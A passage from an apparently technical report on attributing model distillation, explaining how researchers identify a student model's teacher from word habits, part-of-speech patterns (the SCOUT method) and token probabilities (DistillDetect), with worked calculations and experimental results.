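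That is a very slight preference, but training can amplify it. In the standard theory of preference optimisation, the trained model gives a text x a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · exp(R(x) / β)

Here p₀ is the probability before this training, R is the reward inferred from the raters' choices, and β controls how far the model can move from where it started. A choice rate of 52.4% implies a reward difference of ln(52.4 / 47.6), or about 0.096. With β at 0.1, the odds of the word-rich version over its rival rise by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6. This rough estimate is well below the 29-fold rise in "underscore", so repeated rounds of training or some other cause would have to explain the rest.

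The experiment therefore shows that raters of this kind prefer the words, but not that Meta's raters did or that their choices account for most of the effect. The reasons for the preference are conjecture. Juzek and Ward suggest three possibilities: raters tend to be young and most of these words were already spreading, some of the words may be more common in the raters' own dialects, or people hurrying through unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

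A reward can also favour a word by accident, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in the company's own models. After GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could then choose, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI audited its reinforcement learning and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for this personality scored answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem.

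The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. OpenAI believes that reuse of the model's own answers then reinforced the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. The bias in the reward was measured directly, but the effect of the fine-tuning data is an inference, since OpenAI describes no comparison model trained without those examples.

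### Comparing whole vocabularies

A list of overused words leaves out most of what a model writes, which consists of ordinary words. A divergence compares the two vocabularies in full. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from distillation is awkward here, because it becomes infinite when the first text contains a word that the second lacks. Researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each text with the average of the two. If p_i is word i's share of the model's text and q_i its share of the human text, then

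m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The result is zero for identical shares and ln 2, about 0.69, for texts with no words in common.

In a toy vocabulary of "crucial", "central" and "major", suppose the model's shares (p) are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the human shares (q) are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Their averages (m) are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. KL(p ‖ m) is 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln 0.667, or about 0.081, and KL(q ‖ m) is about 0.092. The divergence is the mean of these two values, about 0.086.

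Common words dominate this measure. If "the" makes up 5% of people's words and 6% of a model's, the difference adds about 0.00023 to the divergence. A word that people use once per million words and the model uses twenty times adds about 0.000005, less than a fortieth as much, though a reader would notice that difference far sooner.

This helps to explain an odd result from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Its study *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models. A "tell" is a word, phrase or pattern with gaps that a model uses at least twice as often as people do, subject to a minimum frequency. A second part, published in October (Graphite, 2026), added Claude Opus 5.5. Graphite also measures how far each model's overall word use diverges from that of the human articles. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses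 em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that this divergence fell 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Yet the number of tells fell only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. Opus 5.5 came closer to human writers in its ordinary vocabulary but kept nearly as many peculiarities. OpenAI's models moved further from human word use, with GPT-6 Astra's divergence 8% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Different formulas give different scales, so scores like these are useful mainly for ranking models within one study.

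### Recognising a model by its words

Models also differ from one another. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes how a researcher named Rudnicka compared texts about diabetes and found that ChatGPT preferred "glucose" and Gemini preferred "blood sugar".

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a classifier could identify which model wrote a response. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained the classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They then altered the responses in several ways, and trained and tested a classifier on each altered set.

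| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy on the five models (%) |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1 |
| Responses without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| Responses translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Responses paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1 |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1 |
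| The same letters in random order | 39.1 |

Scrambling the words after stripping punctuation and formatting lowers accuracy by only about six more points, so most of the signal lies in which words a model chooses. A much simpler classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. Its strongest clues for ChatGPT included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and for Claude "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models. Models can share a favourite word, as Fast Company Middle East, reporting on the same study, lists "certainly" as a habit of DeepSeek.

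The classifier still did well on the paraphrased and translated versions, even though another model had replaced most of the wording, so some of the signal must lie in what a model includes and how it arranges it. But Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on paraphrases before testing it on paraphrases, so an investigator whose classifier was trained only on original text might do much worse.

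A model's settings matter less. A classifier correctly identified which of five temperatures a Llama model had used 37.9% of the time, against 20% by chance. Related models are harder to tell apart than competing developers' models, and accuracy fell to 59.8% across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, against 25% by chance.

All these figures are for identifying a text's author when the true author is among the choices. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok and then tested it on Grok's responses, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. They also found that a model fine-tuned on another model's responses keeps recognisable habits of that other model.

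### When the word list comes from another model

Most people who try to spot AI writing use a list of suspicious words. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, has published such lists since October 2024. It ranks phrases by how much more often they occur in AI text than in human text. According to GPTZero's *Discover the most common AI vocabulary words*, the rankings are based on 3.3 million texts, and the company was still updating them in June 2026.

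Schmalz and Tack (2025), in *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?*, tested 245 entries from GPTZero's lists of October 2024 to March 2025. They collected 1,000 essays each from students, ChatGPT and Claude on the same assignments, and trained simple classifiers to separate the human essays from each model's using only the listed phrases. The best accuracy was 75.5% for ChatGPT's essays and 52.2% for Claude's, where guessing would give 50%.

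When Schmalz and Tack let the classifier use every word in the essays, its accuracy on Claude's rose to 96.4%, higher than the best result on ChatGPT's, 92.9%. The list had held accuracy down because its words were more typical of ChatGPT than of Claude. "Fostering" appeared 236 times in ChatGPT's essays and 23 times in Claude's, and "valuable insights" 99 times against 21. Schmalz and Tack suspect that GPTZero had compiled its lists mostly from ChatGPT's text.

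Ranking phrases by ratio also caused a problem, because the phrases with the highest ratios are often too rare to help. "Study aims to explore", which GPTZero put at 144 times the human rate, appeared only twice in the essays. The phrase belongs to scientific abstracts, and a model's habits vary with the kind of writing. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint that found early signs that models overuse one figure of speech in some genres and underuse it in others. In this figure, a writer denies one description and then offers a grander one.

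### New words with each release

The essays in that test came from early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and later versions write differently. Druck found nearly 13,000 tells across recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 65% of them belonged to only one of the three families. GPT-6 Astra favoured corrections such as "rather than" and "not simply", Claude Opus 5 favoured superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured formal transitions such as "furthermore". Tells also change within a family. Only 45% of those found in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra appeared in both.

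Users notice the same turnover in favourite words. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) tracks complaints from people who write software with Claude. In July 2025 a user reported that Claude had answered "Yes please" with "You're absolutely right!", and the phrase became a standing joke until users began complaining about other words around the end of the year. In April 2026 they were complaining about "load-bearing". One user counted it 24 times as often in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. A single user's count is weak evidence for the exact figure, but many others reported the same habit.

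| Model | Phrase | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | "load-bearing" | 12.0 per 10,000 words, against 0.5 in Opus 4.6 | Jadhav |
| Claude Opus 5 | "less like a … and more like" | About 105 times the human rate | Druck |
| Claude Opus 5 | "is genuinely" | 26 times the rate in Opus 5.5 | Graphite |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "this matters" | 116 times the human rate | Graphite |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "can help you" | 8 times the rate in Opus 5 | Graphite |
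| GPT-5.6 Sol | "in addition" | 14 times the rate in GPT-6 Astra | Druck |
| GPT-6 Astra | "need not" | 17 times the rate in GPT-5.6 Sol | Druck |

Use of the em dash, which many readers take as proof of AI writing, changed fastest. Graphite found that Claude Opus 5.5 uses it 99% less often than Opus 5 did. Arena, a site where people compare models, measured a 95% fall in chat replies, from 15.2 to 0.8 per 1,000 words, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, using about one em dash per twenty replies where its predecessor had averaged 6.4 per reply, according to 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上"AI 味* (2026). Anthropic has not explained which change in training was responsible. The em dash was never a reliable sign of AI writing, since Druck found that Opus 5 used it about as often in articles as human writers had before ChatGPT.

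A list of a model's favourite words is useful only if it states the model version and the date. This matters more for attribution than for authorship, because a student model picks up the habits of whichever version its developers queried, and the provider may have replaced that version long before anyone examines the student.

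## Identifying the teacher from the student's text

An investigator who has only a suspected student's writing can compare it with the writing of each possible teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this on students whose teachers they knew. They trained each student, a copy of the small 2019 model GPT-2, on one kind of task using the outputs of one of five open-weight models: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2. The tasks included summarising news articles, answering science questions with reasoning, and following general instructions. The true teacher was always among the five candidates, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

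### From words to grammar

Counting shared words hardly helped identify the teacher. On general instructions, the word counts of a student trained on Llama 3 8B's outputs were about as similar to its teacher's (0.26) as to those of Mixtral (0.27), whose outputs it was not trained on. A measure that also compares meanings did no better. When Wadhwa and colleagues gave a classifier only these similarity scores, it reached about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

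They then measured the probability each candidate teacher gave the student's text, since a teacher should give high probability to text in its own style. But Gemma gave unusually low probability to its own student's film-review summaries, and the ranking was unreliable on other tasks too.

Grammar was a better clue to the teacher's identity. Software can label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, so "let me try" and "help them move" both become verb, pronoun, verb. Wadhwa and colleagues found the 50 most common four-label sequences across the teachers' texts and recorded which ones each text contained. They trained a simple classifier to name the teacher from those records, then applied it to the students' writing. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on sequences of one to four words.

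| What the student had learned to do | Correct teacher, from part-of-speech patterns (%) | Correct teacher, from word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise news | 60 | 58 |
| Summarise medical papers | 71 | 68 |
| Summarise film reviews | 54 | 44 |
| Answer commonsense questions | 69 | 56 |
| Answer science questions | 51 | 48 |
| Answer questions about physical relationships | 59 | 50 |
| Follow general instructions | 55 | 56 |

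Grammar was ahead on six of the seven tasks, and by about six points on average across all seven. The paper's running text gives somewhat different figures for three of these tasks, but the same method wins in each. The advantage is modest, and Wadhwa and colleagues say that the practical value of such accuracy is unclear. The conditions were also easy, since each student had a single teacher and no further training, and the classifier always had the right answer among its choices.

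### How SCOUT compares the candidates

In practice, suspected student models have usually had more training since the distillation, and their teacher may not be among the investigator's candidates. Jang and colleagues designed SCOUT for this situation. It needs only text from the suspected model and each candidate, and it can return no match.

The investigator first sends the same prompts, 200 in most of the tests, to the suspect and to every candidate. Software labels the parts of speech in the first 2,000 characters of each response and counts how often each sequence of three, four or five labels occurs. Punctuation and formatting marks get their own labels. Averaging a candidate's counts over all the prompts gives its profile.

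The profiles differ even when models give the same answer. One prompt asked how many flowers were still fresh in a set of 18 vases. Three models answered 144, but Llama 3.3 organised its answer under headings such as "Step 1: Calculate", Qwen3-8B repeatedly interrupted its text with "let me", and OpenAI's GPT-OSS often left out subjects and articles in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Thus answer: 144 fresh flowers", before it set out a full solution.

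Next, SCOUT removes patterns that every candidate uses at about the same rate. For each pattern it takes the pattern's share of each candidate's profile, then divides the standard deviation of those shares by their mean:

c = s / p̄

If a pattern makes up 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.1% of three candidates' counts, c is 0.04. If it makes up 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.7%, c is 0.94. SCOUT drops the 15% of patterns with the lowest c because they are common in everyone's writing and would otherwise outweigh the distinctive ones.

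The distance between the suspect S and candidate T_k on prompt i is then

δ_i(S, T_k) = 1 − cos(φ(S, i), Φ(T_k))

where φ(S, i) is the suspect's list of counts for that prompt and Φ(T_k) is the candidate's profile. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no pattern in common, so a smaller distance means more similar grammar.

It would be a mistake to name the candidate at the smallest distance. Some models write in a style that resembles almost everyone's, and they would win most comparisons. SCOUT corrects for this by treating each of the other candidates as if it were the suspect and measuring its distance from T_k. The average of those distances on prompt i is μ_i(T_k), and their standard deviation over all prompts is σ(T_k). The calibrated score is

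Z(S, T_k) = (1/N) Σ_i [δ_i(S, T_k) − μ_i(T_k)] / σ(T_k)

with N the number of prompts. A strongly negative score means that the suspect is much closer to T_k than the other models are. Jang and colleagues adapted the idea partly from speaker verification, in which a match between two voices counts for more if few other voices match as well.

Suppose the candidates include A and B, and a student lies at an average distance of 0.30 from A and 0.32 from B. The raw distances favour A. But the other models in the pool lie 0.31 from A on average and 0.42 from B, and the spread σ is 0.05 for both. The scores are then

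Z(S, A) = (0.30 − 0.31) / 0.05 = −0.2

Z(S, B) = (0.32 − 0.42) / 0.05 = −2.0

Almost every model is about 0.31 from A, so the student's distance of 0.30 is typical. The student is 0.32 from B, and very few models are that close to B, so SCOUT picks B as the teacher.

Before naming B, SCOUT checks the gap between the best score and the runner-up. The gap is 1.8 if no other candidate scores below −0.2. The investigator sets a threshold for this gap in advance, using students whose teachers are known. SCOUT would name B if the threshold were 1 but abstain if it were 2.

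### What SCOUT ignores

SCOUT reduces each word to its part of speech, so "a crucial assumption" and "a load-bearing assumption" both become article, adjective, noun. A developer could therefore replace every well-known AI word in the training data with a synonym that has the same part of speech and barely change SCOUT's result. If a student had picked up only the word "load-bearing" from its teacher, SCOUT's counts would be unaffected.

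The separation between words and grammar isn't complete, though, because many distinctive patterns come from a model's set phrases. The ten leading patterns for Qwen3-8B were all variants of "let me", and Llama 3 70B had a pattern of its own because it wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers to one set of mathematics problems. A reader could have noticed both habits. SCOUT counts them along with thousands of patterns that nobody would notice, and compares the rates with those of other models.

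### Tests on students with known teachers

Jang and colleagues first tested SCOUT on models that other groups had built and released. DeepSeek had distilled its reasoning model R1 into two small Qwen models, and various developers had then trained these further to make twelve descendants. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more of R1's text, while the other two had been trained on more of it. The test used ten candidate teachers, including R1, and four sets of prompts, two of mathematics problems and two of ordinary conversation.

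SCOUT assigned all twelve descendants to R1 on every set. The table compares the number it assigned correctly with the results of other methods. Two of those methods asked a commercial language model to judge which candidate's style was closest. The method of Rawat and colleagues uses token probabilities and needs a copy of the student from before the distillation.

| Method | Mathematics prompts, two sets (out of 12) | Conversation prompts, two sets (out of 12) |
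|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Part-of-speech classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 and 12 | 1 and 1 |
| Token probabilities, Rawat and colleagues | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |

Most methods could recognise R1's style in mathematics, where its long, self-questioning reasoning is conspicuous, but their results diverged on the conversation prompts. SCOUT succeeded there because of calibration. Its raw distances, after the same filtering, picked R1 for only two descendants on one conversation set and one on the other. With just five prompts chosen at random from one conversation set, SCOUT still got an average of 11.7 of the 12 descendants right.

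These results are less general than they look because the twelve models descend from two parents and one teacher, which makes them closer to two cases than twelve. SCOUT also had to choose one of the ten candidates in this test. Jang and colleagues counted its answers for the two original Qwen models, from before the distillation, as correct because it named a model other than R1. In a real investigation, those answers would have wrongly identified a model as the Qwen models' teacher.

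A second set of tests did allow abstention. Jang and colleagues trained their own students, each on about 1,000 responses from GPT-OSS, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-8B. The pool of candidate teachers also included Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of them. They used four base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and kept the students whose test scores had improved, 19 trained on mathematics and 19 on conversation. A student counted as identified only if it was matched to its true teacher on both sets of prompts. SCOUT identified 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students, and it abstained for all 38 when the true teacher was removed from the pool. The part-of-speech classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, adapted so that it could abstain, identified 14 of the mathematics students and 11 of the conversation students. With the true teacher removed, it wrongly named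 a teacher for 11 of the mathematics students.

Whether SCOUT avoids false accusations depends on its settings. It drops 15% of the patterns as uninformative, and dropping 10% also produced no false accusations. When Jang and colleagues dropped 25%, SCOUT wrongly named a teacher for 13 of the 19 mathematics students or for all of them, depending on the threshold. The 15% value worked in every group they tried, but it may not work for a new type of model.

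Neither the teachers' sampling settings, such as temperature, nor response length explains SCOUT's results. Jang and colleagues trained students on GPT-OSS responses generated at three temperatures, and the margin by which the students resembled their teacher changed by about 0.014, compared with differences of 0.19 between one teacher and another. Response length could identify some teachers but not others. The evidence does not seem to come from the student's base model either. Ko and colleagues found that two students distilled from GPT, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1, were both identified as GPT.

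### After later training

The descendants had kept R1's grammar through the training that followed distillation. To see when the resemblance appears and whether it fades, Jang and colleagues examined thirteen public series of models whose developers had released a copy at each stage, including several from the OLMo project. The series covered five teachers and models of up to 32 billion parameters. For each copy, they measured how much closer it was to its known teacher than to the other candidates, and compared that margin with the one before distillation.

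The margin grew immediately after distillation in all thirteen series and remained above its starting point after every later stage, including preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. This held for all 68 measurements across two sets of mathematics prompts. The resemblance did not fade steadily. Among the twelve descendants of R1, seven had a larger margin than their parent on one set of prompts, and three did on the other.

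Reinforcement learning probably doesn't change the grammar because the model writes the responses itself, already in the manner it learned from the teacher, and a reward for correct answers has little effect on phrasing. This is an inference, since Jang and colleagues measured how the grammar persists but didn't test why. When a reward favours a particular style, as with the goblins in OpenAI's models, the style can change.

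Training on a second teacher's text does far more to obscure the first teacher. Jang and colleagues took 18 students that had each learned from one teacher and trained them on 800 responses from a different one, testing 36 combinations of student and new teacher. SCOUT named the new teacher in 16 of the 36 cases after 5% of this second round, in 33 after 15%, and in all 36 from 25% onwards. When students instead received more text from their original teacher, SCOUT never switched to naming another.

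The first teacher also became hard to identify. In a separate run with 18 combinations, Jang and colleagues removed the second teacher from the pool and tested whether SCOUT would then pick the first. It did in all 18 cases when the second round had barely begun, and in 15 when the round was 5% complete. By the end it picked the first teacher in only 6, the number expected from guessing. By then, the part-of-speech classifier had also switched to the second teacher in every case.

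There is a general reason why no method of this kind could do better in the worst case. Imagine two possible histories for a model, one in which it trained on Claude's outputs and one in which it did not. Let TV be the total variation distance between the responses the model would give under the two histories, a number that is 0 if the responses are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both histories are equally likely beforehand, the best accuracy anyone can achieve by reading the responses is

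(1 + TV) / 2

With a TV of 0.2, an ideal investigator would be right 60% of the time. If later training has made the two cases indistinguishable, the investigator would be right only 50% of the time. The formula doesn't show how often this happens, but the experiments with a second teacher suggest that a developer could hide the first teacher by later fine-tuning the student on another model's text.

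Hiding the first teacher's signature by training on a second teacher's outputs can make the student less accurate. When the second teacher was weaker than the first, the students' accuracy on two mathematics tests fell by 10.5 and 13.6 percentage points. When it was stronger, accuracy rose by 14.3 points on both. A developer could therefore replace the signature without losing accuracy only if a teacher at least as good were available, in which case the first one would have been less worth distilling.

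By contrast, when Dream-7B trained on responses from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a single round, its margins towards both teachers rose and stayed up through four different programs of later training. Dream-7B fills in its text in several passes instead of writing from left to right.

### When the candidates are related

In all the successful tests, the candidates were fairly distinct models. Jang and colleagues also tried a pool that included related models. They took seven models trained on R1's outputs, six distilled by DeepSeek itself plus s1.1-32B, and tested each one against the original ten candidates and the other six. SCOUT had correctly named R1 as the teacher of all seven with the original pool, but it did so for only one with the larger pool.

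One cause is the calibration. Suppose a student is 0.20 from R1 and the nine other candidates average 0.40, which makes the student 0.20 closer than expected. If six models that are also 0.20 from R1 join the pool, the average falls to 0.32, and the student is only 0.12 closer than expected. Its resemblance to R1 stands out less because six other candidates share it.

The students may also resemble one another more than they resemble R1, since two Qwen models of similar size trained on the same 800,000 examples have more in common with each other than with a teacher many times larger. SCOUT applies the same correction to each candidate regardless of which model is under suspicion, and Jang and colleagues prove that this type of correction cannot in general cancel an unusual similarity between two particular models. The other text-only methods also dropped to one out of seven, while the token-probability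 method, which had the student's earlier version to compare with, still got six.

A result that points to R1 should therefore be read as pointing to R1 or a model trained on R1. Many candidate models are related, because each provider releases a new version every few months and many open-weight models were trained on the outputs of commercial ones. An investigator who has only text may be able to show that a model is related to Claude without showing that its developers ever sent Claude a prompt.

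### How far a student still differs from its teacher

Even when a student's writing is closer to its teacher's than to any other candidate's, the two can be easy to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to decide which model in a teacher-student pair had written a response, where chance accuracy was 50%. The classifiers were right about 75% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B, about 78% for two sizes of Gemma 2, and more than 99% for Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8-billion-parameter student.

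Pairs of Llama models that had not been distilled from each other were no easier to tell apart than teacher and student, with classifiers correct between 61% and 72% of the time. Even after another model had paraphrased every response and software had removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation, the classifiers still told teacher from student 66%, 63% and 83% of the time respectively. A student's writing therefore cannot be expected to pass for its teacher's. The experiment did not test whether a classifier could name the teacher from a list, so it neither confirms nor contradicts SCOUT's results.

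A student can also resemble its teacher in how it acts and still be distinguishable from it. Oderinwale compared ten coding agents and found one student unusually close to its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He also trained a classifier to recognise agents by their sequences of actions. It named the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing, and the student was one of the two easiest to recognise. The student had inherited its teacher's whole vocabulary of actions but used a narrower range of them.

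A shared vocabulary of actions is weak evidence, because coding agents all search, read, edit and test. The order of the actions is more informative. Oderinwale suggests that closer imitation may help the student succeed, but the student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool signatures and its failed runs 19.3%, too small a difference to support the idea. Because the study covers only one teacher-student pair, it can show that working habits sometimes pass on, but it gives no error rate for inferring a teacher from them.

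### What a list of favourite words can support

Public suspicion usually starts when users notice one company's model using another's pet phrases. Words are the best single clue to authorship. Modarres and colleagues tested classifiers on responses from eight model families. The classifiers identified the family 80% of the time from words and short strings of letters alone, and 61% of the time from grammar and general statistics of style, compared with 12.5% for guessing. After the responses were fully paraphrased and stripped of formatting and punctuation, accuracy fell to 54% and 42%, respectively. Both kinds of evidence lost about a third of their accuracy, so grammar held up no better than vocabulary.

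But those classifiers were trained on text from the same models they were tested on. Identifying a teacher requires evidence that persists in a student with its own base model, other training data and habits, and vocabulary is less reliable for this. Rawat and colleagues measured the overlap in word sequences between students and ten candidate teachers. Without an earlier version of the student for comparison, this method identified the right teacher in 33.3% of cases. That is better than the 10% expected from guessing, but the method would still name the wrong teacher twice as often as the right one.

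The two language models that acted as judges are a reasonable stand-in for an attentive reader, since they were told to consider only style, structure and phrasing. On either set of conversation prompts, neither judge matched more than one of the twelve descendants to R1. Yet some tests of distillation assume that vocabulary reveals a student. The scoring guide in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which measures similarity between tool-using agents, lists inherited vocabulary and response templates as signals of distillation. Students do often inherit them, as the experiments on ChatGPT's imitators showed, but shared vocabulary alone is not enough to infer distillation, because models can come to share words without being deliberately distilled.

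The calibration step in SCOUT suggests that an accusation based on a single word requires measuring how often unrelated models use it, as well as the suspected teacher and student. One user counted "load-bearing" 12 times per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.7. If a rival model used it 6 times, that rate would be ordinary if other recent models with no link to Claude used it between 5 and 7 times, but anomalous if they used it less than once.

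The choice and amount of text also matter. In the test by Modarres and colleagues, classifiers identified the author of advice and arguments 95% of the time on prompts of a kind they had not been trained on, but only 36% of the time when the task was rewriting a passage, because the passage determines most of the wording. With only 50 words of heavily altered text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%. A few screenshots chosen because they look suspicious are much weaker evidence than the same number of responses to prompts fixed in advance.

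An anomaly that survives these checks would justify a closer look with a method such as SCOUT. Jang and colleagues warn that even SCOUT's results are not conclusive and should be considered alongside independent evidence of where the training data came from. The largest student they tested it on, at 70 billion parameters, was far smaller than the models at the centre of the 2026 accusations, and they have not yet tested it against a developer who tries to disguise the teacher.

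## Identifying the teacher from token probabilities

If the suspected student is open-weight, an investigator can compute the probability that it would have produced any given text, such as a candidate teacher's answer. An API's short list of the most likely tokens is seldom enough for this, because the next token of the teacher's answer may not be on it.

### Likelihood and perplexity

The likelihood of a text under a model is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If a text has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.016. Longer texts have smaller likelihoods simply because they have more tokens, so researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For a text x of n tokens and a model M, the average loss is

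ℓ_M(x) = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_M(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

In the example, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 here, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. A lower perplexity means the model would have been more likely to write the text.

Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's text lowers the student's loss on that text, and usually on other text by the same teacher. The simplest test would therefore be to compute the student's loss on each candidate teacher's answers and pick the candidate with the lowest loss.

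Rawat and colleagues tried this on 19 small students with known teachers, choosing among four candidates each time. The test identified the right teacher for two of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B and for none of the twelve students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. When they adjusted the loss for how well each text compresses, which discounts repetitive writing, the test was right for all seven of Llama's students but still for none of the others. This would be expected if the score favoured Llama's text whichever model taught the student.

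The loss depends on the text as well as on the student's training. Almost any model can easily predict a short answer under numbered headings, but a long reasoning trace with many self-corrections is harder to predict.

Reversing the test, so that the candidate teacher scores the student's outputs, does not remove the problem. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this reversed test for models that handle images as well as text. When Rawat and colleagues tried it on their language models, it identified the teacher for all seven of Llama's students, two of Qwen's six and none of GPT-OSS's six. It also requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed providers rarely supply.

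### Measuring the shift from an earlier version

DistillDetect, the method Rawat and colleagues published in July 2026, compares the student with an earlier model from the same lineage, called the reference. For candidate teacher k, with answer y_k to a prompt x, the score is

f_k = ℓ_R(y_k | x) − ℓ_S(y_k | x)

where S is the student and R the reference. The score is positive if the student gives the candidate's answer a higher probability than the reference did.

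Suppose the student's loss is 0.6 on candidate A's answers and 0.9 on candidate B's. The simple test would identify A as the teacher. But if the reference's losses are 0.7 and 1.4, A's answers were easier to predict even without training on them. The student's loss is only 0.1 below the reference's on A's answers and 0.5 below it on B's, so DistillDetect would pick B.

The investigator collects each candidate's answers to the same set of about 200 public prompts and cuts every answer off at 2,048 tokens so that length does not reveal the teacher. One rule picks the candidate with the highest average score. A second rule sorts each candidate's scores from highest to lowest and picks the candidate that has the highest score at the most positions, which prevents a few extreme answers from deciding the result.

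DistillDetect ranked the true teacher first for all 19 students when it used the students' own base models as references. For one student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the true teacher already ranked first after 32 training examples, whichever of the three teachers had written them. The investigator did not need the distiller's prompts, since probing the students trained on mathematics with programming tasks gave the same result.

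Rawat and colleagues then tested seven public students of DeepSeek-R1, including s1.1-32B. DistillDetect picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven, on both sets of prompts. Here too, each student had one main teacher, and they had the exact model each student started from.

### Hidden instructions and hidden reasoning

A distiller can change a teacher's style by giving it detailed instructions. For example, a prompt that specifies its own format can suppress Llama 3.3 70B's numbered step headings. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on Llama's answers to such a prompt, then tested them without using their knowledge of the prompt. DistillDetect identified Llama as the teacher of only two.

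To make up for the missing instructions, they put a few of the student's own answers before each question sent to the candidates, so that the candidates would imitate the format. This raised the result to three out of four. The fourth student, built on Google's Gemma 3, remained unresolved.

Missing reasoning traces reduced accuracy more. When Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven public students fell from 100% to zero. On one set of prompts, R1's responses averaged 5,086 words, of which the final answer made up 284. The students had learned from the whole response, so the answers alone were a small and unrepresentative sample of their training data.

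The teacher's final answers are enough to identify it when the student was also trained only on final answers. Llama 3.3 writes no separate reasoning trace, yet DistillDetect ranked it first for all of its students in the main test. With a closed teacher such as Claude, the hardest case would be a student trained on reasoning that the distiller had somehow obtained but the investigator cannot see.

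### Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher

Like SCOUT, DistillDetect accepts the top-ranked candidate only if its lead over the runner-up is large enough. The same candidate must rank first on two sets of prompts, with a lead significantly above a threshold on both.

The threshold is difficult to set. In 76 trials, half of which left out the true teacher, the best single value for the 19 students gave the right verdict 65 times. The same value was right in only 15 of 28 trials on the seven public models. Rawat and colleagues therefore also set the threshold on some of the students and tested it on the rest, holding out either all the students of one base model or all the students of one teacher. The table counts students, and the last two columns come from trials without the true teacher.

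| True teacher | Students | Teacher ranked first | Teacher accepted | Wrong teacher accepted, new base model | Wrong teacher accepted, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the shift depends much more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write long reasoning traces, and training on them produces a large shift. Llama's plain answers produce such a small shift that six of its seven students fell below the threshold, even though Llama ranked first for all of them. Lowering the threshold enough to detect Llama's students produces false matches for the others. A company that trains on only the finished answers of a closed model may cause a shift as small as Llama's.

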